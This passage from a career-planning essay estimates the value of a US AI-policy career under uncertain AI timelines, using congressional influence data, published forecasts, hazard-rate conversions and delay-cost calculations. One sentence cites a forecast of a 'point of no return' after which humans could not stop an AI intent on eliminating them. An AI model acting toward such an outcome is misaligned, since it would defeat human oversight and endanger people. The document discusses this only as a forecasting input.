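People often claim that committee staff in Congress shape the substance of bills more than most members do. 80,000 Hours quotes Senator Ted Kennedy as saying that staff do 95% of the detailed work of drafting and negotiating bills. Julie Chon, the Senate Banking Committee staffer who came from finance, said that she and her colleagues "developed Senator Dodd's positions". Such remarks are good evidence that staff do most of the work, but weaker evidence about influence, because staff draft within limits that legislators set. The remarks also mostly concern experienced staff, so they support a higher value for middle posts than for the lowest ones.

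Some evidence suggests that influence begins earlier. Sara Hagedorn's 2015 doctoral dissertation concludes that even the most junior congressional staff help develop ideas and present them to members. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide to where to work, a strong performer in Congress may go from intern to an influential policy role in two to three years, and some offices let junior staff write legislation and lead meetings. Other offices are strictly hierarchical. The first year is usually unpromising in any office. One former intern told 80,000 Hours that he spent much of his time opening the mail so that more important people would not be exposed if a letter contained anthrax.

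*How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) measures elected members' legislative output with a score that combines how many bills a House member introduces, how far those bills get and how significant they are. The average member scores 1, and first-term members average 0.611. Becoming a committee chair roughly quadruples a member's score, other things being equal, so a chair who would otherwise be average scores about 4, between six and seven times as much as the average first-term member. This ratio is much smaller than 25 to 1 and closer to the 9 to 1 that results if each of two promotions triples a person's impact.

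Influence may rise more or less steeply with rank than this. The score counts only bills that a member sponsors, so it leaves out amendments, quiet work on other people's bills and blocking bad ones. Chairs may also have become less powerful since the study's data ended in 2013. An article in The Hill reports that House committee chairs got an average of only 1.3 of their own bills into law in 2019–20, and subcommittee chairs 0.6. LegBranch's *The value of seniority in today's House of Representatives* finds that moving from the minority to the majority party raises a member's effectiveness as much as about seven terms, or fourteen years, of service.

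Crosson and colleagues also show that a staffer's influence depends on whom she works for. They compared the scores of House members from 1997 to 2013 with the total experience of their legislative staff. Each extra year of staff experience went with a 0.13-point rise in a committee chair's score and a 0.013-point rise in a first-term member's. For most other members, the rise was close to zero. They controlled for lasting differences between members, but a chair who plans ambitious bills may hire experienced staff to work on them, so the staff may not have caused the whole rise. Even so, a graduate who models only her own job title will miss much of the variation in her influence.

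The executive branch provides the strongest case for a steep ladder, because a president can act within days or hours. *The US AI policy landscape* cites the naval quarantine that President Kennedy imposed during the Cuban Missile Crisis without convening Congress to debate it. If decisions about transformative AI resemble that crisis, a few people at the top will make most of them, and a decisive-moment model should use a steeper ladder than an accumulation model. But people without high rank can also become important in a crisis. The same guide notes that COVID-19 turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers almost overnight.

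In the accumulation model, these views affect the running example as follows. Each row changes one rank value and keeps the original timeline distribution and promotion chances.

| View | Junior / middle / senior value | Expected value | Break-even rate | Share of value after 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1 / 5 / 25 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 61% |
| Junior staff get real responsibility | 3 / 5 / 25 | 44.4 | 4.1 | 48% |
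| Experienced committee staff shape most bills | 1 / 15 / 25 | 67.5 | 6.2 | 56% |
| Influence sits at the top | 1 / 5 / 100 | 72.8 | 6.7 | 82% |

The last column shows how much the career depends on transformative AI arriving late. The break-even rates are harder to interpret because they depend on which value the graduate holds fixed. She could express the view that influence is concentrated at the top by lowering the other values instead, to 0.25, 1.25 and 25. The ratios and the 82% would stay the same, but the break-even rate would be only 1.7. She should therefore fix the value she knows best. For most people that is the value of the junior post, since they can ask people now in that post what they have achieved.

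### Who would otherwise hold the post

Amounts such as £36 million per MP are gross values, with nothing subtracted for what the next candidate would have achieved. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* multiplies the gross value of a researcher's work by 30% to allow for this. The student describes the 30% as a judgement call and found no measurements to support it.

If 1, 5 and 25 were also gross values, multiplying them by 30% would reduce the graduate's total from 34.4 to 10.3 and her break-even rate to just under 1. If the same 30% applied to the think-tank job, the comparison between the two jobs would not change.

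But the percentage may differ between ranks. Many applicants could do a junior job equally well, whereas the runner-up for a senior post may have quite different priorities. With 10% for junior posts, 30% for middle and 50% for senior, the net values are 0.1, 1.5 and 12.5. The total is 11.9, not far from 10.3, but the ratio of senior to junior net value rises from 25 to 125, and 75% of the total comes after 2036.

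The value of influencing public money also depends on how the government would otherwise have spent it. Christiano points out that if a politician makes some spending three times as effective, a third of its final value would have existed anyway, so she should count only two-thirds. That would reduce his £75 million to £50 million.

### Constraints from superiors and party

Officials often have to work on policies they disagree with. White House staff, including career officials, must advance the administration's policies whatever their own views. In Congress, the majority party chooses the committee chairs and decides which bills come to a vote, so minority-party staff have less direct influence.

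Suppose that the graduate's party is out of power half the time, and that middle and senior posts are then worth half as much. Their average values fall by a quarter, to 3.75 and 18.75. If junior posts stay at 1, the total falls from 34.4 to 27.0 and the break-even rate falls to 2.5. Applying the full correction to Christiano's figures would double-count part of it, because his estimate already allows for voters, other politicians and the difficulty of coordination.

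### The chance of doing harm

Policy often has unintended consequences, and someone with influence can use it badly. Under *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a commenter argued that much past safety research had been harmful because it made AI easier to commercialise. In reply, the student suggested a 90% chance that the work reduces risk and a 10% chance that it increases risk by the same proportion. That leaves 80% of the original value (0.9 minus 0.1), which would reduce the graduate's total to 27.5.

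If the chance of harm is 30%, only 40% of the value remains, and at 50% the career is worth nothing. Above 50%, a promotion makes things worse because it gives her more power to do damage. Harm may also be more likely in senior posts, where fewer superiors can stop a bad idea. If the net effect is 80% for junior and middle posts but only 40% for senior ones, the values become 0.8, 4 and 10, and the total falls to 22.4.

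The commenter thought that adjusting such percentages mattered less than explaining how earlier safety work did harm and planning how to avoid the same mistakes. For a policy career, that would mean studying AI rules that backfired before writing new ones.

### Whether government has a say

If private companies make all the important decisions about transformative AI, a senior official may have little influence over how it turns out. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy how likely it was that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI at an advanced level they call AIR-10. The question assumed that such AI would first appear in the United States, by 2035. The average answer was 34%, with 28% among the forecasters and 40% among the experts. Participants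 were very unsure, with 90% confidence intervals that ran from 11% to 61% on average.

A government that doesn't lead the project can still control chip exports, test models and regulate the companies that build them, so multiplying the graduate's rank values by 34% would undervalue her influence. Suppose her influence keeps its full value if government leads and half its value otherwise. The factor is then 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.67, and her total falls to 23.0. Across the confidence interval, the factor ranges from about 0.56 to 0.81, so the large uncertainty about who leads has a fairly modest effect. Her assumption about officials' influence over a private project matters more. If they had none, the factor would be 0.34 and her total 11.7.

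Her choice of agency could matter too. Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control the project if government led it. The chance of a project under a civilian department, such as the Department of Energy, is therefore only about 18% (0.34 × 0.54).

Corrections for party, harm and government's role together reduce the graduate's total from 34.4 to 14.5 and her break-even rate from 3.2 to 1.3 units a year (27.0 × 0.8 × 0.67 ≈ 14.5). Government is still a better choice than a think-tank job initially valued at 2 units a year, because the corrections for harm and government's role apply to that job too. Think-tank research can also do harm, and it has less effect if government has no say, so the job is worth only about 1.1 units a year. Technical research inside an AI company would need only the correction for harm. If it were also initially valued at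 2 units a year, it would be worth 1.6 after that correction, which is above the break-even rate of 1.3 and so better than government.

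## Choosing a timeline distribution

In both basic formulas, S(t) and a(t) come from a timeline distribution. Most people choosing a job cannot build one from scratch, so they use published forecasts. These differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are predicting when different events will happen.

### Which event to date

A career model needs the date after which the work stops mattering. Ord told Wiblin (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he forecasts transformative AI for this reason. Most forecasters instead predict when an earlier milestone will occur.

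AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates when AI will reach the *automated coder* milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median estimate in April 2026 was mid-2028. A legislative aide would still have plenty of work to do after this milestone.

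In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published the same month, Ryan Greenblatt estimates when two broader events will happen. AI reaches *parity* in a field when firing all the humans in it would do less damage than going back to the AI of 2020. His median dates are early 2031 for parity in AI research and late 2034 for parity in everything needed to maintain the AI industry and win wars, including mining, manufacturing and strategy. In the running example, the graduate is certain to be in a junior post in early 2031, but by late 2034 she is more likely to be in a middle one.

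The gap is wider in Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. His median for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034, but he gives only a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that milestone. He also gives a 25% chance that a *point of no return*, after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them, will come within three years of the same milestone, and a 50% chance that it will come within ten.

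Question wording alone can move a forecast by decades. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* reports on an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of the full automation of every occupation only by 2116. These answers are hard to reconcile, because both questions asked what would be technically possible and an occupation is mostly a set of tasks.

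The graduate should choose the event that would end her work. If she drafts rules on how AI companies test their models, automated AI research is a reasonable deadline, because rules written after it may come too late. If she works on unemployment insurance, her work may matter most after AI research is automated.

When a forecast dates an earlier event than the one she needs, she has to add the lag between them, and adding the medians can give the wrong answer. Suppose the first event takes one year with 60% probability and ten years with 40%, and the second then takes one or ten more years with the same odds, independently of the first. Each delay has a median of one year, but the chance that both are short is only 36%, so the median total is eleven years, not two. Greenblatt notes the same effect in his own forecasts. His medians for AI research parity and for AI that matches top experts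 at virtually everything are about 3.5 years apart, yet he expects the second to follow the first by only about 1.75 years if the first comes before 2035. She can avoid this error by drawing a random date for the first event and a random lag, adding them, and repeating this a few thousand times.

### Ord's argument for broad timelines

In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones, mainly because well-informed people disagree. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country full of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. A narrow distribution around either date assigns almost no probability to the other. Ord thinks that is unreasonable, because when people with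 similar knowledge disagree, the other side's view is the better one about half the time.

Ord also points out that many forecasters have broad distributions. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but his 80% interval (the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile) runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI compiled in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

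The disagreement between Amodei and Erdil is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were describing different events. Their forecasts would still differ somewhat even if they agreed completely about how AI will develop. The range within each person's forecast is better evidence, since it concerns a single event.

Ord warns that a broad range of possible dates does not justify picking a convenient one. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't, because experts also consider no eruption credible.

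### The newest forecasts

In AI Futures Project's most recent forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which the group published in August, has more detail on the late tail.

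The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records. The panel defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on scoring AI forecasts. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, uses a different definition. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

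| Forecaster | Event | Median | Tails and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | Before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 20% after January 2035; assumes progress as fast as technically feasible |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 10% by 2027, 10% some time after 2050 |
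| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Parity in AI research | Early 2031 | 30% by the end of 2028; leaves out aggressive policies to slow AI |
| METR, February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | About 2032 | A model's result, not a person's overall view |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | A weaker version has a date of August 2028 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 25% after 2045 |
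| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 10% within 3 years, 10% after 100 years |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | AI better than humans at every task | 2047 | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | AGI, as defined above | 2050 | Given arrival before 2100 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | All occupations fully automatable | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |

The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median panelist gives that an 80% chance. The chance of arrival by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and the unconditional median is later than 2050. A model that uses 2050 as its unconditional median makes transformative AI look nearer than the panel expects.

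Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, in which 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. These shares of respondents can't be treated as probabilities, because someone who picked "within two years" might have been 90% sure or 40% sure. The poll also shows that some respondents use a loose definition of AGI. An event they think has already happened can't be the deadline for a career that starts in 2027.

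Some forecasts are too vague to use in a model. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to tell next year whether the forecast came true.

### Converting a forecast into yearly probabilities

Forecasters usually publish cumulative probabilities for a few dates, but the formulas require a probability for every year. Ord, for example, gives 10% within three years, 20% within five (the estimate he uses for his book project), 50% by 2038 and 90% within a hundred years. The following table shows the conversion, counting from the start of 2026 and treating his median as the start of 2038.

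| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of no arrival before it | Chance of arrival in it, given none before | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2028 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 3.5% |
| 2029–2030 | 10% | 90% | 11% | 5.7% |
| 2031–2037 | 30% | 80% | 37.5% | 6.5% |
| 2038–2125 | 40% | 50% | 80% | 1.8% |
| Later or never | 10% | 10% | – | – |

Subtracting each cumulative probability from the next gives the second column. For 2031–2037, that is 50% minus 20%, or 30%. Dividing by the 80% chance that transformative AI has not arrived by 2031 gives a 37.5% chance that it arrives during the period, given that it has not arrived earlier. The chance that it does not arrive during those seven years is therefore 0.625. If the hazard rate is constant within the period, the chance of no arrival in each year is the seventh root of 0.625, or about 0.935, so the hazard rate is 6.5%.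 The probability of arrival in a single year is the hazard rate times the chance of no earlier arrival, which is 5.2% for 2031 (0.065 × 80%) and 4.9% for 2032 (0.065 × 74.8%).

The hazard rate is low after 2038, even though AI will presumably be more advanced by then. If transformative AI still hasn't arrived by 2060, it has probably turned out to be much harder to build than people expected, so the chance of it arriving in any particular year after that should be low. A broad distribution nearly always has a falling hazard rate in its late tail for this reason.

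For a policy career it also helps to group the years by presidential term, because elections decide who gets appointed. Ord reads Kokotajlo's distribution as giving a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. The hazard rate, which is the chance of arrival in a given year if it hasn't happened already, is about 11% a year in the current term, 15% in the next and 10% in the third. A Democrat hoping for an appointment in January 2029 has a 72% chance of reaching that date before transformative AI arrives on Kokotajlo's figures and a 90% chance on Ord's.

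Forecasts also need updating as time passes. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival within one year. If that year ends without it, subtracting those 10 points from the current term's probability and scaling the remaining 90 up to 100 changes the four figures to 20%, 39%, 14% and 27%. This update accounts only for the passage of time, and new evidence can easily outweigh it, as it did for Kokotajlo in 2026.

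### Mixing several forecasts

A person who finds several forecasters credible can combine them into a *mixture*. She gives each one a weight, with the weights adding up to 100%, and takes the weighted average of their probabilities for each year:

a(t) = w₁ × a₁(t) + w₂ × a₂(t) + …

When combining forecasts, she should average the probabilities rather than the dates. If one forecaster is certain of 2030 and another is certain of 2050, averaging their probabilities gives each of those two years a 50% chance. Averaging the dates gives 2040, which both forecasters rule out.

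Mixtures of forecasts have fat tails because one forecaster who gives a high probability to very early or very late dates is enough to raise the average there. Suppose three people give chances of 40%, 5% and 2% that transformative AI arrives by 2029, and 2%, 5% and 35% that it arrives after 2060. An even mixture gives 16% to the early tail and 14% to the late one, each higher than two of the three forecasters gave. Ord suggests that a mixture of the forecasts from Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra would be reasonable to use.

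The next table mixes Kokotajlo's timeline distribution with Ord's. The figures for Ord and the running example assume a constant hazard rate between the known points. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Distribution | Before January 2029 | January 2029 to January 2033 | January 2033 to January 2037 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 28% | 35% | 13% | 24% |
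| Kokotajlo, with a two-year lag | 10% | 38% | 22% | 30% |
| Ord | 10% | 20% | 16% | 53% |
| Even mixture of Kokotajlo and Ord | 19% | 28% | 15% | 39% |
| Three-quarters Kokotajlo, one-quarter Ord | 24% | 31% | 14% | 31% |
| Running example, from 2027 | 13% | 21% | 15% | 50% |

The graduate in the running example holds a view close to Ord's. The second row shows why forecasts must be about the same event before combining them. Kokotajlo is forecasting AI that equals top experts rather than a transformed world. If the transformation takes two more years, his probability for the current term falls from 28% to about 10%, the same as Ord's. So their disagreement about the next few years may be mostly about how long the transformation takes once AI equals top experts.

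Weights should also reflect how independent the forecasters are. Alexander says he mostly defers to AI Futures Project and sides with Eli Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones. Giving both Alexander and Lifland full weight would count much of the same research twice.

AI Futures Project uses a mixture of three methods to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. They separately extrapolate the length of software tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. In August, Kokotajlo found that the three methods gave nearly the same answer, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement deserves only modest weight, because he chose the inputs to all three and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

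A model's forecast can also depend heavily on a single setting. METR reports that changing the setting in the AI Futures model that controls whether progress on longer tasks accelerates could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures forecasters, allows for unknown errors by widening the model's distribution. His version of the model gave about a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. This nearly doubles the probability of arrival after January 2035, from just over 10% to 20%. The adjustment is roughly equivalent to mixing in a 1 in 8 chance that the model is wrong and the automated coder arrives after 2035.

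### Whether 2026 justifies more weight on the early years

An even mixture gives all the forecasters equal weight, but some have been more accurate than others. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone, including Todd, had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the general public did so the most. Leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Their record is a good reason to give superforecasters' late dates less weight than their general reputation suggests.

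The November forecast rests on more direct evidence. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, but now all the group's forecasters think 2027 is likely.

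Other people also shortened their timelines during the year. Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shortened his estimate for AGI from 3–5 years to 2–3 years. According to Inc. Russia, his co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November. These aren't independent confirmations, since everyone was reacting to the same few systems, and Hassabis and Legg both work for a company that sells AI.

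In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) reviewed the evidence available by July and shortened his timelines by only about a year. Useful AI agents had arrived earlier than he expected, and AI companies' revenue had grown very quickly. But AI was still bad at messy practical work such as running a shop. He also thought that automating AI research might not speed it up much if researchers lacked the computing power to run more experiments. By 2030, the industry will be using such a large share of the world's chips that it can no longer grow by taking them from other uses, so progress could slow.

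Three further points limit how far the graduate should move towards the early years. Todd's scores cover what AI could do over 18 months, and a forecaster who underestimated that progress could still be right that society will take decades to change. Ord told Wiblin that even a superintelligent system might need six months to twenty years, depending on the job, to learn to perform at a senior level. And the AI Futures dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, but the graduate needs a forecast that allows for a slowdown. If she gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, her overall estimate is 45% (0.6 × 0.75).

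She can favor the early years by changing the weights in the mixture, without discarding the later forecasts. Moving from an even mixture to one with three-quarters of the weight on Kokotajlo's forecast raises the chance that transformative AI arrives before January 2033 from 47% to 55%. It still leaves a 31% chance of arrival after January 2037, when she would be ten years into her career.

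## Calculating the expected value of a career

The basic formulas require only the chances of promotion, the value of each rank and a probability distribution over AI timelines. An early attempt to combine all three for a policy career appeared in a footnote and three comments on the Effective Altruism Forum in the summer of 2022. It estimates the value lost through delay rather than the value of the whole career, but both calculations use the same sums.

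### A deadline in twenty years

A footnote in tlevin's post, which urged people early in their careers to try technical AI safety research, compares starting a policy career now with first spending a year recruiting other people to work on AI safety. A year is 5% of a twenty-year career, but the recruiter may need to bring in more than 0.05 of a person as productive as herself because, as tlevin pointed out, the year she gives up may be her last rather than her first. Someone who starts a year late gets every promotion a year late, so when AI arrives she has spent one year less in her most senior post.

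tlevin estimated that starting a policy career a year late reduces its lifetime impact by 10–20%. The estimate assumes that AI arrives in roughly twenty years and that the person gets about four promotions before then, each of which triples her impact. The footnote doesn't show the calculation, but we can reconstruct it. Four promotions divide the twenty years into five stages, which we can assume last four years each. Her yearly impact in these stages is 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, so her total impact is 4 × (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81) = 484. Starting a year late removes one year at 81, which is about 17% of the total. If the delay instead removed a year from the first stage, the loss would be only 1/484, or 0.2%.

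The timing of the promotions can account for the whole range from 10% to 20%. If she gets all four in the first twelve years, at three-year intervals, she spends eight years at the top, and each of those years is 10.5% of her total impact. If her impact grows smoothly from 1 to 81 over the twenty years, the last year is about 20% of her total.

### A constant yearly chance

Todd objected on 2 July that twenty years is only most people's median estimate. This leaves a 50% chance that AI arrives later, and by then she would be so productive that the extra years would add a great deal of expected value.

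Todd suggested using a constant hazard rate instead. In his calculation, AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and a person's impact grows by 30% a year until it reaches 100 times its starting level, which takes eighteen years. A year's delay then reduces lifetime impact by 6.6%. Impact rises about as steeply as it does in tlevin's calculation, so the smaller loss must come from the different treatment of timelines.

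Todd did not give the length of the career, but assuming forty years produces a result close to his. If her first year's impact is one unit, the eighteen years of growth contribute about 186 units, after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first. The remaining twenty-two years at the peak contribute about 537, for a total of about 723.

Now suppose she starts a year late. Work she would have done in her tenth year happens in the eleventh, and there is a 5% chance that AI arrives in between and makes it worthless. The same is true of every other year's work, so the whole career loses 5% of its expected value, or 36 units, however the value is spread over the years.

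If she retires on the same date as before, she also loses her final year at the peak, which would have been worth 100 units. There is only a 12.9% chance that AI has still not arrived after forty years, so the expected loss is another 13 units. The two losses total 49 units, or 6.8% of 723. If her career is one or two years longer, the figure is about 6.6%.

The steepness of the ladder matters only through that final year:

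| How impact grows | Cost of a year's delay with no retirement | Cost in a 40-year career |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5% | 5.7% |
| 30% a year, up to 100 times | 5% | 6.8% |
| 30% a year, up to 1,000 times | 5% | 8.5% |

A steeper ladder increases the number of units lost to a delay, but it increases the value of the whole career by nearly the same proportion, so the percentage lost hardly changes.

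Todd concluded that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the person about 7% more productive for the rest of her career, or if she spends it finding a path that is 7% better, which he thought might be quite achievable. If the delay reduced her career's expected value by 17%, the required improvement would be 20%, since 1/0.83 is about 1.2. With a 7% reduction instead of 17%, the recruiter has to bring in about 0.07 of a person like herself rather than 0.17. The 0.07 figure is close to the simple answer of 0.05 that tlevin had warned against.

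### One formula for both answers

We can write the loss from a year's delay for any timeline distribution. Let u(t) be the expected rank value in year t of the career, which is the part of the basic formulas in square brackets, and let N be the last year before retirement. Then:

Loss = Σₜ a(t) × u(t) + S(N+1) × u(N)

The sum covers the work that is lost because the one-year delay moves it to after AI arrives. The last term is the value of the final year of work, multiplied by the probability that AI has not arrived by retirement. Dividing the loss by the career's expected value in the accumulation model gives the percentage of that value lost to the delay.

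The sum of a(t) × u(t) is also the expected value in the decisive-moment model, so apart from the retirement term, the loss from delay is the career's decisive-moment value divided by its accumulation value. This loss is large when AI is most likely to arrive in the years when the person would be most senior.

A fixed date is the extreme case. If the deadline is at the end of year twenty, a(t) is zero for the first nineteen years and 100% in the twentieth, when her impact peaks. The formula gives a loss of 81 units, as before. The table below compares several timeline assumptions, assuming a forty-year career wherever the date is uncertain.

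| When AI arrives | How impact grows | Cost of a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| In exactly 20 years | Four promotions, each tripling impact | 17% |
| In exactly 20 years | 30% a year, up to 100 times | 17.5% |
| 3.5% chance each year (median about 20 years) | 30% a year, up to 100 times | 5.8% |
| 5% chance each year (median about 14 years) | 30% a year, up to 100 times | 6.8% |
| 2% a year for ten years, then 7% (median about 17 years) | 30% a year, up to 100 times | 8.0% |

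The fairest comparison is between a fixed date in twenty years and a 3.5% yearly chance, because both use the same career ladder and have nearly the same median. Replacing the fixed date with the yearly chance reduces the loss from 17.5% to 5.8%. With the yearly chance, about 68% of the career's expected value comes after year twenty, all of which the fixed date excludes.

### When the risk is lower at first

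In a reply the same day, tlevin accepted the objection. He or she had already noticed the problem with using a single date and had tried to build a fuller model, but got values that made no sense and gave up. But tlevin thought a constant 5% was also too simple, because many people expected a low risk for the next decade and a higher one in the 2030s. If they are right, a constant 5% discounts the next decade's work too heavily. It would then undervalue a year of recruiting, which leads to more technical research within a few years, and favour starting the policy career at once.

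When Todd tried a hazard rate of 2% for ten years and 7% after that, the expected value lost to delay rose to 8%. Only about 5% of the forty-year career's expected value comes from the first ten years, so the 7% rate applies to nearly all of it. Weighting each rate by the value it applies to gives 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 7%, or about 6.8%, and the lost final year adds 1.2 points.

The correction makes postponing a policy career look worse, which seems to contradict tlevin's objection, but it also makes the extra research from recruiting more likely to appear before AI. A year's delay now reduces the policy career's value by 60 units instead of 49, a 22% larger loss. Research that appears five years from now is 17% more likely to come before AI than under the constant rate, and research that appears in ten years is 36% more likely to. tlevin's objection therefore holds if the extra research appears,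 on average, more than about six and a half years from now. If most of it appears within "a few years", the correction slightly favors the policy career.

Todd also warned against using the same discount rate for recruiting and for direct work. If the movement stops growing before AI arrives, recruiting someone a year earlier is valuable because the movement reaches its final size sooner. If it is still growing exponentially when AI arrives, recruiting someone a year earlier is worth roughly the growth rate at that time.

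### Projects that pay off on one date

The calculation is shorter for work that produces nearly all its value at once, such as the book Ord discusses in the Forethought essay. He allows five years for planning the book, finding a publisher, writing it, waiting for publication and waiting at least another year for it to have an effect. After publishing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, he had thought there wasn't enough time for another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight, since a new book would keep 80% of its expected value.

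The expected value of a single payoff should be discounted by the full probability that AI arrives before it. Starting a year late reduces the expected value by much less. On Ord's timeline distribution, AI has about a 6.5% chance of arriving in the sixth year if it hasn't arrived already, so postponing the book by a year reduces its expected value from 80% of its full value to about 75%.

The discount determines how much better a delayed project has to be than one that pays off immediately. A project that keeps 80% of its value has to be 1.25 times as good. By the same distribution, a project that takes ten years keeps about 57% and has to be 1.75 times as good. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. These thresholds make his guess plausible because, as he notes, a person's best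 option is often several times better than their second best. He adds that AI safety and governance probably have fewer people working on them now than they will later, which makes immediate work more valuable and can matter more than the chance of being too late.

### A six-year delay

Long training raises the same problem on a larger scale. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) uses a Metaculus forecast to estimate how much of a career's value would remain after a six-year delay. Around January 2023, Metaculus users gave a median date of July 2027 for artificial general intelligence, with a 9% chance that it already existed and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, about six years away. Anyone planning a career has to assume that it doesn't exist yet, so the 41% is divided by the remaining 91%. The delayed career therefore keeps about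 45% of its value, and the training has to make the person a little more than twice as effective to be worth it.

Those probabilities are now out of date. At one point in mid-2026, Metaculus's median forecasts were September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first general AI, with a range of March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI. If that range covers the middle half of the forecast, the forecast implies about a 40% chance that general AI arrives after mid-2032. A six-year delay would therefore look slightly worse than it did in 2023.

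The 45% is the chance that the person can start before AI arrives. It equals the share of her expected impact that remains after the delay only if the hazard rate is constant and she never retires. The hazard rate fell over time in the 2023 forecast, which gave an 11% chance of arrival after 2050. This implies a rate of about 12% a year until 2029 and 6% a year from then until 2050. If the rate stays at 6% after 2050, and she has the same impact every year of a career ending in 2063, she could expect about 11.0 working years before AI arrives if she started in 2023. Only 4.4 of those fall in the first six years, so the delay leaves her with 60% of her expected impact. Much of that impact comes from futures where AI arrives late, and a six-year delay removes a smaller share of it in those futures.

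Lawsen also assumed that work done after AI arrives is worthless, though he called this very unlikely. He did not think of a PhD as six years of lost work, since some students publish useful research before they finish.

Todd objected to a different assumption, that a year of work is equally valuable whenever it happens before AI arrives. He estimated that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year, and that if AI came soon, the community would still be growing by 10–20% a year when it arrived. That could make a year of work now worth three to ten times as much as a year a decade later. Research also has steps that people must do in order, so 100 people working for one year achieve far less than ten people working for ten years.

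In reply, Lawsen listed reasons why later work might be worth more. People who work just before AI arrives have a much better idea of what it will be like, and experienced researchers may become more useful as the field fills with juniors who need direction. Todd agreed that he should have mentioned these effects. Neither estimated the net effect, and the growth rates alone are large enough to outweigh the difference between 45% and 60%.

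Lawsen also replies that a PhD may remove the most junior years of a career instead of pushing every year back, a point that matters at least as much for government careers. In tlevin's model, the loss is 0.2% in the first case and 17% in the second.

### A thirty-year career, step by step

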